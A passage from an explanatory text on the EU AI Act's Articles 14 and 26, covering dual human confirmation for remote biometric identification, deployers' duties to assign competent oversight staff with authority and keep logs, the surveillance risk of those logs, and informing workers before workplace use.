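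Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, except in fields such as law enforcement and border control where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. Separate confirmation is important because two people who read the same convincing report could easily make the same mistake.

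Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Better Regulation's *AI Summary of Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Other laws may set a different period. The authority requirement addresses the bank employees' problem most directly. A loan officer who can only read out the system's decision would not have enough authority to oversee the system, so the bank would need to appoint someone who can change the decision.

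A deployer's duty to keep logs doesn't cover those held by the provider of a rented model. Keeping logs longer also increases the risk of surveillance, because six months of logs that include the overseers' actions are a detailed record of how each employee works.

Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Anna would then know that an agent will distribute the complaints. But this duty covers only the fact that she will be subject to the system, and doesn't by itself entitle her to the monthly table showing who gets the difficult ones.
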